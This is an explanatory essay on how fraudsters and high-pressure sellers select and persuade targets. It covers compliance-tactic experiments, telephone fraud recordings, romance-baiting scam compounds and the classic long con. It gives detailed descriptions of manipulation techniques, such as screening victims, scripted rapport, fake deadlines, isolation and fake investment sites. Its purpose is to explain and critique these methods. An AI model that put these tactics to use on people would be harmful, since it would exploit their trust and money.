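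Adaptive selling means changing the approach to suit the customer or the situation, and it seems to help. A meta-analysis of 155 samples, covering more than 31,000 salespeople, linked it to better performance whether salespeople rated themselves, managers rated them, or researchers used objective measures. Another meta-analysis gave standardised coefficients of 0.27 for adaptiveness and 0.28 for knowledge relevant to selling. (A standardised coefficient expresses how strongly two things go together once other factors are taken into account, with 0 meaning no relationship.) Kerr and Marcos-Cuevas (2024), in *Reclaiming the contingent nature of the determinants of salesperson performance*, found across 150 studies that the way researchers measure performance significantly affects results in this field, so small differences between coefficients mean little.

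Adapting to someone requires less understanding than it appears to. A seller can mention the warranty, see the customer's attention wander, and try the price instead, without knowing why the warranty failed. The psychic reader adapted in a similar way by changing a holiday to a day out with friends.

### Are callous people better at spotting weakness?

Many people believe that ruthless people are especially good at spotting the vulnerable. Psychologists have tested this belief using two personality traits. Psychopathy combines callousness and superficial charm with impulsive behaviour, and Machiavellianism is a cynical, calculating readiness to use other people.

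Some evidence supports the belief that manipulators read people. Wheeler, Book and Costello (2009), in *Psychopathic Traits and Perceptions of Victim Vulnerability*, showed male students short films of people walking, shot from behind, and asked how vulnerable each person would be to a mugging. Students with higher psychopathy scores were better at telling which walkers had been victimised. Book, Costello and Camilleri's *Psychopathy and Victim Selection* (2013) repeated the exercise with violent prisoners. Those who scored higher on the manipulative and unfeeling aspects of psychopathy judged more accurately and more often cited the person's walk as a reason.

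However, *The Big Bad Wolf?* (2014), by Black, Woodworth and Porter, found that people with such traits tended to see weakness in people generally, and did not find that they judged vulnerability more accurately. Someone with that bias will be right about everyone who is vulnerable and wrong about the rest, and he will remember the successes. He may also approach more people than a less biased judge would, which benefits him if he loses little when an approach fails.

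Tests of how well people judge what others think or feel give even less support to the idea that manipulators are good at reading people. In one common test, people look at photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's thoughts or feelings. Richell and colleagues (2003), in *Theory of Mind and Psychopathy*, found that psychopathic prisoners did about as well on it as other prisoners. Paal and Bereczkei (2007) measured how well people understood the thoughts of characters in stories, and found no relationship with Machiavellianism. Lyons, Caldwell and Shultz (2010) found that more Machiavellian people did worse at mind-reading.

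None of these experiments involved fraud, and recognising someone who is easy to mug is a different task from recognising someone who will wire money abroad. But the experiments give little support to the idea that manipulators have an unusual general ability to understand others. Manipulators may differ from other people mainly in what they are willing to do with an ordinary ability.

### Scripts and screening inside a fraud

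The rental scammers studied in *The gift of the gab* do not seem to have relied on reading each target closely. When researchers exchanged emails with them, the scammers answered at least one question in most of their emails but left some question unanswered in two-thirds of them. Some still sent prepared text well into a conversation, and it occasionally answered a question, apparently by accident. The scammers used a wide range of persuasive techniques, but they got British culture wrong and gave enough warning signs to alert a potential victim. Some people presumably overlook those signs, since otherwise the scammers would have to write better emails.

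The most detailed account of selection comes from romance-baiting scams, which build an emotional bond online and then steer the target into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, mostly trafficking survivors who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. The workers began with mass messages, such as texts that seemed meant for someone else. One survivor said that in the first few conversations they had to learn the person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decided whether to continue.

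The workers looked for money and susceptibility, which they judged from signs such as loneliness, eagerness to connect, quick replies and a lack of scepticism. They dropped people who had limited means, replied infrequently, kept expressing doubts or failed to form a rapport. The next stage could take weeks or months of daily messages, so pursuing the wrong person could waste a lot of time. This fits Herley's rule well, although the interviews don't show how accurately the workers chose.

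The worker asks about a target's job and investment experience to judge whether she is worth pursuing, and about her hobbies and daily schedule to learn what to talk about and when to write. She may take the questions as personal interest, and she can't tell from the attention that follows whether the worker has understood her or merely found her answers suitable. Persistent doubts were among the reasons workers dropped people, so expressing doubts early may end the approach.

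Workers then took much of the conversation from scripts. A survivor from Malaysia told Gressel and colleagues that workers had prepared dialogues to copy and paste, as well as extensive training, including in giving the target "emotional value" and in a personality test. Recruits with no experience could start quickly, and the operation depended less on social skills. This is strong evidence for the script explanation, at least in the early and middle stages, because a business that needed people with a gift for reading character could hardly staff itself with people it had tricked or trafficked.

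Once a worker following the script had gained a target's trust, senior specialists took over to get the money. Gressel and colleagues describe this stage as requiring improvisation, careful reading of emotional cues and quick responses to resistance. Skilled labor is expensive, so the groups saved it for the few people who had come through all the earlier stages and might each lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

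## Which tactics do fraudsters and high-pressure sellers use, and how strong are they?

An untrained worker can get through most of a fraud by following a script only if the script's lines work on many different people. Many such lines are compliance tactics, ways of asking or framing that make a yes more likely without improving the offer. Fraudsters and lawful sellers use largely the same tactics. Psychologists have measured how much difference some of them make, and police recordings show which ones telephone fraudsters use.

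### Seven rules of thumb

The best-known classification comes from the American psychologist Robert Cialdini. He spent almost three years among car sellers, fundraisers, telemarketers and others in similar trades, often as a trainee, and in *Influence* (1984) he sorted the tactics he saw into six principles. He added a seventh, unity, in 2016. Each principle describes a way to exploit a rule of thumb that usually serves people well, such as returning favours or listening to experts.

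The fraud examples in the table come from *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud* (Shadel and Pak, 2007), which analysed recordings of telephone fraudsters. The home-shopping examples come from the *Investor Fraud Study* (2006) by the NASD Investor Education Foundation, which later became the FINRA Foundation.

| Principle | What the persuader assumes about the target | In a fraud | In a lawful sale |
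|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | She feels she owes something to anyone who does her a favour. | A caller promises her a prize and asks her to buy something small in return. | A cheese counter hands out free samples. |
| Commitment | She dislikes going back on her word. | A coin dealer insists that she has already ordered the coin. | A car seller has her pick the colour and fill in a form before they settle the price. |
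| Social proof | When unsure, she copies other people. | A caller selling an investment mentions 800 other shareholders. | A counter on a home-shopping channel ticks up with each bracelet sold. |
| Liking | She says yes more readily to people she likes. | A coin dealer offers to pick out the nicest coin for her and split the payment. | The presenter chats like someone she might have over for tea. |
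| Authority | She defers to officials and experts. | A caller introduces himself as a constable with the Canadian border patrol. | A pharmacist recommends a cough medicine. |
| Scarcity | She wants a thing more when she may lose the chance of it. | A caller who offers to recover her earlier losses says the deadline is two days away. | A clock on the screen counts down the minutes left at the sale price. |
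| Unity | She trusts members of her own family or group. | A caller claims that her maiden name is the target's surname, so they may be related. | An alumni association offers its graduates car insurance. |

The persuader can use any of these on a complete stranger. Even so, the target would be wrong to give up the rules altogether. An accurate counter on the screen is real but weak evidence that other people think the bracelet is worth the money, whereas the fraudster's constable is made up and so is evidence of nothing.

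### Two requests instead of one

Sellers often make one request to prepare the target for another. In the foot-in-the-door tactic, a small request comes before a large one. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the original experiments in 1966. In one of them, a caller asked Californian housewives a few questions about the soaps they used. Three days later, he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing the household products. Fifty-three percent of these women agreed, compared with 22 percent of women who had received only the large request.

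The usual explanation for the foot-in-the-door tactic is that people who grant a small favour come to see themselves as helpful, or want to act consistently. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, reviewed several such processes, including reactance, the urge to resist pressure, which can work against the persuader, so the details of the procedure matter. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had the same person or a different one make the second request, either immediately or two days later. The tactic raised compliance in every combination except when the same person made the second request immediately, which is how a salesperson would normally make it during a single visit or call.

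*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that nobody has matched Freedman and Fraser's result. It also describes a direct repeat of their experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003, the foot-in-the-door tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013, it had no significant effect in either country.

Door-in-the-face starts with a request so large that nearly everyone refuses it, then follows with a smaller one. In 1975, Cialdini's team asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and only 17 percent agreed. The team first asked other students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two years. After refusing that, half of them agreed to the zoo trip. Cialdini attributed this to reciprocity, because the smaller request looks like a concession and people feel they should make one in return. A seller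 uses the same tactic when he shows a couple a $20,000 package and then claims to have found one for $8,000.

This experiment has held up better. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues, in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated it in Germany. They approached 410 people on the Cologne campus and found almost the same pattern, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

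Meta-analyses find smaller effects than the famous original studies did. The meta-analyses report a correlation, r, between using a tactic and getting a yes. When about half of all the people asked say yes, an r of 0.15 corresponds to a gap of roughly 15 percentage points, such as 57 percent saying yes when the tactic is used and 42 percent when it isn't. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports an r of 0.17 for foot-in-the-door and 0.15 for door-in-the-face, even under the best conditions.

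A promise is also easier to get than an action. *The Door-in-the-Face Persuasive Message Strategy* (2012) found that the tactic had an effect of r = 0.126 on agreeing to a request, but only 0.052 on carrying it out, which was not statistically significant. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy*, which had more studies to draw on, found 0.14 and 0.08. A fraudster has no use for a promise to pay, which may be one reason so many want the card number before the call ends.

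*Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* also concluded that both tactics need a prosocial topic, meaning a request to help someone or support a good cause. If so, they should do little to sell a mattress. But a seller can present a purchase as a way to help someone. One of the coin dealers recorded by police said he was "going to look pretty bad" if the target didn't buy the coin.

### Changing the deal

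In the lowball tactic, the persuader gets a yes and then makes the terms worse. A car salesperson agrees on a price with the customer, goes away, and then claims that the dealership would lose money unless she pays $500 more. Cialdini's team tested the tactic in 1978 by asking students to take part in an experiment and revealing its 7 a.m. start only after they had agreed. Fifty-three percent complied, compared with 24 percent of students who were told the start time at the outset.

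Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, pooled 19 published studies and found that 53.7 percent of people complied with low-balling and 32.6 percent without it. The correlation was 0.21, larger than the pooled figures for the other two tactics. The tactic may work because people feel bound to the action or to the person they said yes to, or because they worry about looking cheap if they back out. In two experiments, the effect shrank or vanished when a different person announced the higher price. If that holds for fraud, a team that passes the target from one caller to another loses some of the tactic's effect.

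The lowball also fails when the price rises too much. In one experiment that Burger and Caputo describe, researchers sought $2 donations to the American Cancer Society. When they asked for the full amount at once, 26.3 percent of people gave it. When they asked for $1.50 and then 50 cents more, 40.5 percent gave the full $2, but only 10.8 percent did when they asked for 50 cents and then $1.50 more. Across the five studies in which the cost rose by at least half, people who got the lowball agreed slightly less often than people who were told the full cost at the start, though the difference could be due to chance.

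The fourth tactic, "that's not all", improves the offer before the customer can answer. Jerry Burger tested it in 1986 at a campus bake sale. Some customers heard that a cupcake and two cookies cost 75 cents. Others heard that the cupcake cost 75 cents, and a moment later that the price included two cookies. Seventy-three percent of the second group bought, compared with 40 percent of the first. A 1998 experiment with chocolates found that the tactic helped sell a small, cheap box but not a larger, more expensive one, probably because customers think harder about a bigger purchase.

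### What a modest effect is worth

These effects are modest for any one target but can be worth a lot to a seller. In Burger and Caputo's data, a lowball multiplied the odds of a yes by 2.41. If 5 percent of a dealer's customers would buy at the full price, multiplying those odds (5 to 95) by 2.41 raises the share to about 11 percent. That more than doubles the dealer's sales, though most customers still don't buy.

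This is an illustration, not a forecast. Experimenters can ask people for $2 or for answers to 75 maths questions, but they can hardly ask for their savings. The pooled studies were also all published, and researchers are less likely to publish results for a tactic that failed. The experiments cannot show whether the tactics are weaker for large sums, as they were for the large box of chocolates, or stronger when used by someone who has practised them every day for ten years.

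### What fraudsters say on tape

American investigators recorded many telephone fraudsters between 1995 and 2003. They looked for elderly people who kept losing money to telephone fraud and diverted those people's calls to the investigators' offices. When a fraudster rang, an investigator posed as the victim and taped the pitch. The investigators' agencies gave the tapes to AARP, where Shadel and Pak worked.

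Accounts differ on how many tapes there were. The NASD Investor Education Foundation gives a total of 650, from 12 agencies. Shadel and Pak transcribed more than 300, and the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Persuasion* gives the same number for tapes "secured and transcribed". Anthony Pratkanis, a social psychologist who led the research team, said in his *Testimony to United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2005) that he and Shadel had analysed more than 250. That figure comes from a separate analysis, which they published as a handbook for fraud fighters. The other numbers fit together if the agencies handed over about 650 tapes and the team transcribed over 300 of them. Coders then analysed 128 transcripts for the main study. Shadel and Pak list only six agencies in their methods, presumably the ones whose tapes they ended up using.

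The 128 transcripts covered seven common types of scam, with up to 20 transcripts each. Coders looked for 13 tactics and found 1,112 uses of them, or nearly nine per call. (The foundation's report, published a year earlier, gives 1,103.) The most common tactic, with 249 uses, was what the researchers call phantom fixation, in which the caller offers something the target badly wants but cannot really have, such as a jackpot or a huge return. Scarcity came next with 168, followed by claims that the firm was reputable (121) and flattering price comparisons (106).

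The mix of tactics varied by scam. Callers selling investments relied on claims about their firm's reputation, large returns and other investors, and never used threats. Callers selling protection against identity theft used fear most often, at 45 percent of their tactics. Lottery, sweepstakes and travel callers mostly described the prize and said how few people had been chosen.

The number of tactics in a call is a poor measure of how persuasive it is. Coin dealers used about 14 per call and typically asked for $500 to $1,000. Callers who offered to recover money lost in an earlier fraud used fewer than four and asked for roughly $2,000 to $8,000. Shadel and Pak suggest that these callers need to do less persuading because their targets are desperate to get their money back.

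### Fitting the pitch to the target

Some callers collected information before making an offer, much as workers in romance-baiting scams do, to decide whom to pursue and what to say. Police raiding boiler rooms (offices where teams of fraudsters make calls) found "open sheets", printed questionnaires that one caller fills in for the next. The questions covered the target's age, marital status, income, credit cards and experience with lotteries, as well as whether she handled her own financial affairs and whether she had a problem with paying a fee. The caller also graded how excited she sounded.

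Callers wrote advice to colleagues in the margins. One noted that a target's husband had died of cancer and suggested asking her to donate to a cancer society. Another warned that a man had little money left and proposed getting him to sell or mortgage his house. A con artist told the foundation's researchers that he spent the first 15 minutes of every call to one devout woman praying with her, because she left all her decisions to God.

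Shadel and Pak and the foundation both conclude that fraudsters fit their pitches to the victim's psychology. The coded transcripts show only that tactics vary by type of scam, with 19 of the 21 possible pairs of types differing in their mixture of tactics. A coin dealer's script would differ from a lottery seller's even if each of them read it word for word to everybody. The evidence that fraudsters tailor pitches to individuals is vivid but limited, and comes mainly from the open sheets and interviews with con artists. Only 52 of the 1,112 coded tactics were questions that could help a caller do this, although callers may have asked more of them in earlier conversations.

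### What the tapes cannot tell us

The tapes show what fraudsters say but not how well it works, because the person on the line was an investigator playing a part and the researchers had no calls without the tactics for comparison. The fraudsters also believed they were calling people who had already paid once, so their pitches to new targets may differ.

Even if most abusive calls end without a payment, we cannot conclude that abuse puts people off, because callers may resort to it only when they are already failing. Pratkanis played the senators a recording of a man he called Sean, who asked "Helen", an investigator, whether she was stupid or mentally ill, and told her he would have slapped her if she had been in front of him. Sean's earlier calls had been friendly and had failed.

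Shadel and Pak suggest that many tactics together put the target into a haze, which several con artists call "ether". They reason that each tactic raises compliance by itself, so a rapid series of them should raise it much more. This might be true, but the effects don't necessarily add up, because a target who notices the fourth trick may start to doubt the first three. Most of the evidence for the haze comes from con artists describing their own skill and victims saying afterwards that they didn't know what they had been thinking.

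### Official letterheads and strong feelings

Psychologists at the University of Exeter prepared *The psychology of scams* (2009) for the Office of Fair Trading, then a British consumer-protection agency. The report combined interviews with victims and a computer analysis of the wording of many scam letters, emails and websites. Two kinds of appeal stood out in all types of scam.

The first appeal was to trust and authority. Scammers made their offers look as though they came from an official institution or an established business. Authority was one of the rarest tactics on the American tapes, with 25 uses, but the difference is mostly due to how it was defined. The American coders counted "authority" only when a caller gave orders from a position of power, and counted claims to be a reputable firm separately. Together, the two categories account for 146 uses, or 13 percent. A letter may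 also depend more on looking official than a phone call does, since the recipient has only the paper to judge by.

The other appeal was to what the Exeter psychologists call visceral triggers, which are basic desires and fears such as greed, the wish to avoid pain and the wish to be liked. In theory, someone picturing a huge prize, or an end to her back pain, has less motivation to read the rest of the letter carefully. The psychologists also found scarcity cues, requests for small steps that draw people in, and the phantom fixation seen in the tapes.

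Their own interviews and questionnaires complicate this account, since victims reported putting more thought into scam offers than other people did, and some had regarded the payment as a long-odds bet. Such a bet can look reasonable. One caller on the American tapes wanted $800 to release a prize of $100,000. Someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance he is telling the truth will value the offer at $1,000 and may decide to pay, even if she is thinking clearly. Her only mistake is the 1 percent estimate, and the larger the promised prize, the smaller the chance she needs to give it before the fee seems worth paying.

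### Deadlines, tiredness and isolation

High-pressure sellers also control how long the target has to decide, how tired she gets and whom she can talk to. Some of the evidence comes from laws against these tactics. The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices bans sellers from falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. It also bans them from making customers feel that they cannot leave until they sign, from ignoring a request to leave a customer's home, and from telling a customer that their job depends on the sale, which is close to what the coin dealer did. The bans suggest that sellers use these methods, but they don't show how common the methods are or how well they work.

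Selling in the home gives the seller an advantage because the customer can't just walk out, as she could in a shop, but has to make the seller leave. In 1972 the FTC adopted a rule that gives door-to-door buyers a few days to cancel. It cited complaints that salespeople lied to get through the door and used high-pressure tactics once inside.

Sellers of timeshares, which are rights to use a holiday property for part of each year, typically offer a gift or a cheap stay to people who attend a presentation at the resort. The presentation can last for hours and may use several of the tactics already described, starting with a favour, moving from an expensive package to a cheaper one, and ending with a price that is good for that day only. One of the travel callers on the police tapes attached a sales tour to a bargain holiday and assured the target that it would take "only one hour" of her trip.

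Long presentations may work because people want to leave, rather than because their self-control wears down. If the seller will not take no for an answer, a tired couple may sign because it is the quickest way to get home, particularly if they believe they can sort it out later. Shadel and Pak suggest something similar about the abusive callers, whose targets may do as they are told just to get off the phone. The laboratory evidence for the self-control explanation has weakened. In 2016, 23 laboratories jointly tested whether using self-control on one task leaves people with less of it for the next, and found an effect close to zero.

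Telephone fraudsters impose deadlines on their targets and isolate them with a few sentences. Among callers who offered to recover lost money, nine of the 11 appeals to scarcity were about limited time. One of these callers told a target she was "under oath" not to discuss the case with anybody, and another caller recommended secrecy because of other people's jealousy. Sean's colleague Victoria told Helen it was illegal to hang up. When Helen asked Sean for a work number to ring him back on, he said he was calling from an automatic dialler and nobody could reach him on it, not even his wife.

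## How does a long con work, and how is the victim kept quiet?

In a long con, a crew builds trust over days or months before taking a large sum, whereas a telephone fraudster often wants a card number before the call ends. The crew also has to plan for what the victim will do after losing the money. The best-known description of long cons comes from David Maurer, a linguist at the University of Louisville who collected criminal slang. Confidence men gradually explained their trade to him, and his book *The Big Con* (1940) describes the three games that made them most of their money in the early 20th century.

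In a short con, the crew takes whatever money the mark (the con artists' word for a target) has on him. In a long con, they send him home to get more. They then cheat him in a "big store", a fake betting shop or broker's office where the staff and the other customers all work for the crew. Maurer traces the idea to Ben Marks, a card cheat in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in the late 1860s. Marks filled a shop window with bargains at a dollar each, which he never sold, and people who came in for them ended up playing cards.

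### The fake stock exchange

The game known as the rag used a fake stock exchange. *Anatomy Of A Con*, a local-history website's account of Lou Blonger's gang in Denver, recounts the game as Len Reamey described it to the prosecutor Philip Van Cise. Gizmodo's *How to Spot a Sucker from 50 Paces*, an excerpt from Amy Reading's book *The Mark Inside*, describes how another crew played the opening stages on J. Frank Norfleet, a Texas rancher, in Dallas in 1919.

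The first crew member, the roper, looked for a prosperous stranger. In Denver he watched for well-dressed men buying out-of-town newspapers and asked one of them about a local street. If the man couldn't answer, the roper asked whether he knew anyone in town. If the man knew no one, the roper claimed to be a tourist too and suggested seeing the sights together. In Dallas, Reno Hamlin eavesdropped at the station and the hotels before choosing Norfleet. Hamlin dressed as a fellow countryman and mentioned a fine carload of mules he had seen at Dublin, Texas. Norfleet, who had just sold those mules, took the remark for a happy coincidence.

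Next, each crew planted a wallet for the victim to find. The Denver crew dropped it on the pavement, and the Dallas crew slipped it into Norfleet's armchair in a hotel lobby. Papers inside identified its owner as a stock trader for a powerful firm. The owner was the insideman, who ran the rest of the game. He thanked the two finders and said his firm sent him coded telegrams that made its trades a sure thing. In Denver, he added that he was not allowed to trade for himself, so he needed somebody else to do it.

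The Denver insideman gave the roper and the mark $500 each of his own money to bet at the exchange. Minutes later the clerk paid them $1,000 each. They took the money back to the insideman, so the demonstration cost the crew nothing. Before anyone had asked the mark for money, and while he was out of the room checking the price, the other two agreed on how much to take from him, perhaps $20,000 (more than $300,000 today).

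The three then made a much larger trade, partly on credit. The clerk counted out what looked like $62,000, mostly dummy bundles with real notes on the outside, and handed it to the mark. As they turned to leave, the roper disobeyed his instructions and asked for their credit slips back. The clerk then pretended to discover that neither man had an account. He said he would still pay, but only after each man showed he could have covered a $20,000 loss.

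By this point the mark thought he had won. He saw the money he needed to fetch as proof that he was solvent, not as a stake. The insideman promised to provide it himself, but the next morning a telegram arrived saying that his uncle was away. The roper offered his own savings, and the mark took a train home for his share, with instructions to tell nobody.

After the victim returned, the crew gave him a reason why he had to bring cash instead of using a bank deposit. He left the cash at the exchange while the three went out for a cold drink, and the manager took it to a safe-deposit box. The roper then appeared to lose everything by buying a stock he had been told to sell. The insideman attacked him, the clerk threatened to call the police, and the three men hurried out.

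Maurer divides the big con into ten stages. The table applies them to the rag.

| Stage, with the con men's name for it | What the crew learns | What the mark wrongly infers |
|---|---|---|
| Find a well-off victim (putting the mark up) | He has money and no friends nearby. | Nothing, since he has not noticed anyone. |
| Gain his confidence (playing the con) | His business, his plans and roughly what he is worth. | He has met a friendly traveller by chance. |
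| Steer him to the insideman (roping) | He will follow a new friend's lead. | He made this acquaintance himself, by finding the wallet. |
| Explain the scheme (telling the tale) | Whether a secret profit tempts him. | The profit is certain because the market is rigged. |
| Let him win (the convincer) | He follows instructions and hands the money back. | The exchange is real and pays its customers. |
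| Settle the amount (the breakdown) | How much cash he can raise. | He is only proving that he is solvent. |
| Send him home for it (the send) | He can keep a secret from his bank and family. | The insideman is trusting him with a fortune. |
| Take the money (the touch) | Whether he suspects anything. | The roper's stupidity lost it. |
| Get him out of the way (the blow-off) | Whether he will leave quietly. | The insideman will help him win it back. |
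| Forestall the law (the fix) | Whether he has complained. | The detectives helping him are honest. |

According to biblio-excerptise's reader's notes on the later edition, *The American Confidence Man*, Maurer thought an insideman needed "a superb knowledge of psychology" to control the mark for days or weeks. Maurer had learned most of what he knew from con men, whom this view flattered. The structure of the game seems to deserve more credit, because the mark responded as almost anyone in his position would, and the crew had an answer ready for each objection. If the Denver mark didn't agree to a trade, the roper agreed for him.

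Norfleet's one check was to make the insideman describe the wallet in detail before giving it back. This was sensible, but the wallet did belong to the insideman, so he passed. The check confirmed who owned the wallet, but not whether the papers inside were genuine.

### Does the mark have to be dishonest?

Maurer wrote that a confidence man prospers "only because of the fundamental dishonesty of his victim." One Useful Thing's *When the cackle-bladder isn't enough* quotes a passage in which he says con men wanted a mark with "larceny in his veins." In the con called the rag, the mark agreed to profit from a rigged market and signed for credit he did not have.

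Whatever a crooked offer reveals about the mark, it lets the crew explain why the profit is certain and why he mustn't mention it to his banker. It also makes him a reluctant witness, since he would have to admit that he meant to cheat somebody. The Christian Science Monitor's *A victim turns the tables on con men* notes that victims often worried the police would come after them too.

But Maurer's evidence can't show that honest people were safe. The crews offered everyone a crooked deal, so everyone who lost money had gone along with one. We would need to know how many people turned the offer down, and whether they were more honest or just more suspicious. Maurer also thought that people in general had at least a dash of larceny, which a skilled con man could build up. If nearly everyone has it, it does little to distinguish marks from other people.

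Norfleet doesn't fit the theory well. He had banned gambling from the ranch where he was foreman, and he said he never told a lie. He refused the $100 reward the insideman pressed on him for returning the wallet, though the roper accepted his. He still lost heavily. He presumably agreed at some point to profit from the rigged market, but by then he had spent days with men who treated it as ordinary business.

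Modern fraud contradicts Maurer more directly. The woman with the missing cats wanted to pay a vet. People who move their savings after a fake security alert are trying to protect their own money. The workers in romance-baiting scams screened for money and loneliness, and did not mention looking for dishonesty. Some frauds, such as the email offering a share of a corrupt official's millions, still depend on a guilty secret. But a fraudster who can get secrecy another way, for example by claiming that a bank investigation is confidential, doesn't need the victim to do anything wrong.

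The sociologist Erving Goffman suggested that con men avoided remorse by regarding the mark as a fool who wanted illegal gain but lacked the decency to admit it. His *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952) is mainly about what happens to the mark after the loss.

### Why the loser needs consoling

After taking the money, the crew sometimes left one man behind to calm the victim. Con men called this "cooling the mark out". An angry victim might go to a policeman the crew had not bribed, or warn future marks.

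Goffman argued that the mark is angry about more than the money he lost. A man who joins a sure thing is partly trying to prove to himself that he is shrewd. Until then he may have protected that belief with excuses, such as never having had a fair chance or not caring about making money. He gives up these excuses when he puts money in, because he is now claiming to be the sort of man who can make a quick profit. When he loses, he has shown himself that he isn't, and he has no defence ready. The cooler's job is to supply one by offering him a new way to judge himself, or a different explanation of what happened, that he can accept.

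In the rag, the crew prepared an explanation for the loss well before it happened. After the roper faked his first blunder, the insideman took the mark aside, remarked that his friend was not too bright, and asked him to share a hotel room with the man to keep an eye on him. This let the roper watch the mark, who thought he was the one supervising. When the money disappeared, the mark could go home believing that he had judged the deal correctly and that his friend's stupidity had ruined it.

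He could also believe the money was not quite gone. The insideman sent him to San Francisco, promising to win his $20,000 back there. He then received telegrams directing him to Chicago, then to New York, and finally home to wait. Goffman calls this stalling. The mark has nobody in front of him to be angry with, and he can get used to the idea of losing the money before he is certain it is gone.

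Other crews relied on fear. In the fight-store swindle that Maurer describes, the mark bet on a boxing match after hearing that one of the boxers would deliberately lose. In the sixth round, the man he had backed collapsed, spurting blood, and a "doctor" pronounced him dead. Everyone, including the mark, rushed out of town to escape arrest for manslaughter. One Useful Thing describes another trick, the cackle-bladder, in which the insideman shot the roper with blanks and handed the mark the gun, while the roper spurted blood from a rubber bladder in his mouth. Goffman's theory isn't needed to explain why these victims kept quiet, because a man who believes he is wanted for murder will do so whether or not he feels shrewd.

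### Restaurants, employers and rejected suitors

Goffman thought cooling out happens throughout society. People need it when they lose a position they had claimed and the loss suggests they were never fit for it. Someone who retires because of old age also loses a role, but the loss doesn't reflect on them in the same way.

A restaurant hostess soothes customers who feel insulted by the service. An employer makes a failed executive a vice-president with little to do, or lets him resign instead of firing him. Medical schools may steer a weak student towards dentistry, and a woman who turns down a suitor may ask him to be her friend. Sometimes a senior person breaks the news because his word carries more weight, or a friend does because he knows which excuse will suit. Goffman calls the psychotherapist the society's cooler, whose job is to send disappointed people back into the world no longer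 able to cause trouble. A restaurant has more reason to pacify people than a con crew does, because the crew can leave town.

Some people refuse to be pacified. They may complain to a higher authority, break down, or set up in business for themselves. Others "turn sour", doing what the job requires but with no goodwill. Norfleet also refused to be pacified. The Christian Science Monitor reports that he told the public what had happened to him and then caught the swindlers in his own sting. People can also protect themselves beforehand by joking about an ambition or keeping a second one in reserve, so that failure matters less.

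The essay is an argument by analogy and presents no data. Goffman also applies its central idea too broadly, to pensions, deathbed prayers and a hostess apologising for the soup. His claim about fraud is narrower and easier to test. He says many victims keep quiet because silence lets them hide the failure from others, even if they can't hide it from themselves.

### How many victims admit it?

According to Maurer, con men and police officials agreed that roughly 90 percent of victims never complained. The figure was a guess, and the con men might have been boasting.

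Better evidence comes from surveys of known victims. Shadel and Pak, who also analysed the police tapes, surveyed 80 victims of investment fraud and 80 of lottery fraud. When asked simply, only 10 to 20 percent of the investment victims acknowledged having been defrauded, depending on the wording, compared with 14 to 56 percent of the lottery victims. In a second survey, a different group of 125 victims was asked a series of increasingly specific questions about investments, and 62 percent acknowledged having been defrauded.

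If all investment victims answered as the first group did, a survey with one simple question would find between a tenth and a fifth of them. This is a serious problem for estimates of how common fraud is, and researchers who compare victims with non-victims may have counted many victims as non-victims.

However, the survey did not test whether shame was the reason. Some people may not have wanted to tell a stranger. Others may have thought they had made a bad investment, as a skilled fraudster would want them to, and some may have expected the money to arrive eventually. Detailed questions could explain the 62 percent, by helping people recognise what had happened to them or making it easier to admit. Differences between the two groups could also explain it.

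Gallup found that people often give practical reasons for not reporting scams. But it could ask only about scams that people acknowledged, so it probably missed the victims who were most ashamed or had never realised they were scammed. Shame very likely keeps some victims quiet, but we can't tell how many from these figures.

### The long con at a distance

A romance-baiting scam uses much the same sequence online, with a different story. Gressel and colleagues divide the fraud into contact, trust-building and extraction. They interviewed five victims, as well as low-level workers and 30 senior insiders, such as team leaders, compound managers and money launderers.

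After the first contact and screening, the worker suggests moving to an encrypted messaging app for privacy. This begins to isolate the target and puts the conversation beyond the safeguards of the dating site or social network. In the daily messages that follow, the worker describes an invented past and claims to share the target's interests and values. The persona is usually rich. One survivor of a compound in Myawaddy, Myanmar, played a woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask for details about the work and she would seem not to need their money. The worker gradually brings up investment, as something the new friend happens to be good at and is willing to teach.

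Most of the staff make contact with victims and build their trust. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87 percent, or about 260, did these two jobs. The remaining 40 or so included the managers who extracted the money, along with those who handled strategy, money laundering and technology. The researchers mapped the division using floor plans drawn by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by personnel managers. Other divisions may be organised differently, although insiders consistently described the handover to senior specialists.

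Maurer's crews divided the work in a similar way, with the roper finding the mark and the insideman taking his money. But Maurer's con men were proud professionals who shared the proceeds, while the workers in the compounds faced violence if they missed their quotas. Managers also kept the workers in debt with inflated charges, and one worker said they were billed even for "breathing seaside air."

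The big store has become much cheaper. The Denver crew needed rooms, a blackboard, a clerk and extras to play the other customers. A survivor from a compound in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, had heard from his team leader that a copy of an investment website cost a little over $200, with versions for laptops, tablets and phones. The target puts in a small sum, sees it grow, and can often withdraw some of it. The withdrawal shows only that the operators were willing to pay out a small amount that day, but she will probably take it as proof that the site is legitimate.

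The operators then press the target to make larger deposits before an opportunity passes. When she tries to withdraw her money, they freeze the account, report a system error or invent a fee. The fee works like the Denver clerk's request for proof of solvency. The target sees a large balance that she believes is hers, and the new payment seems like a small cost to release it. Each fee also stalls her, because as long as there is one more to pay, she doesn't have to conclude that the rest of the money is gone.

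The operators carry on until she has nothing left or stops responding, and then abandon her. They have little reason to console her, since she knows only an invented name and they may be on another continent. Compound managers also have their own version of the fix, securing protection from the local authorities. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 0.05 percent of the perpetrators are ever caught.

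## Who falls for fraud, and can it be predicted?

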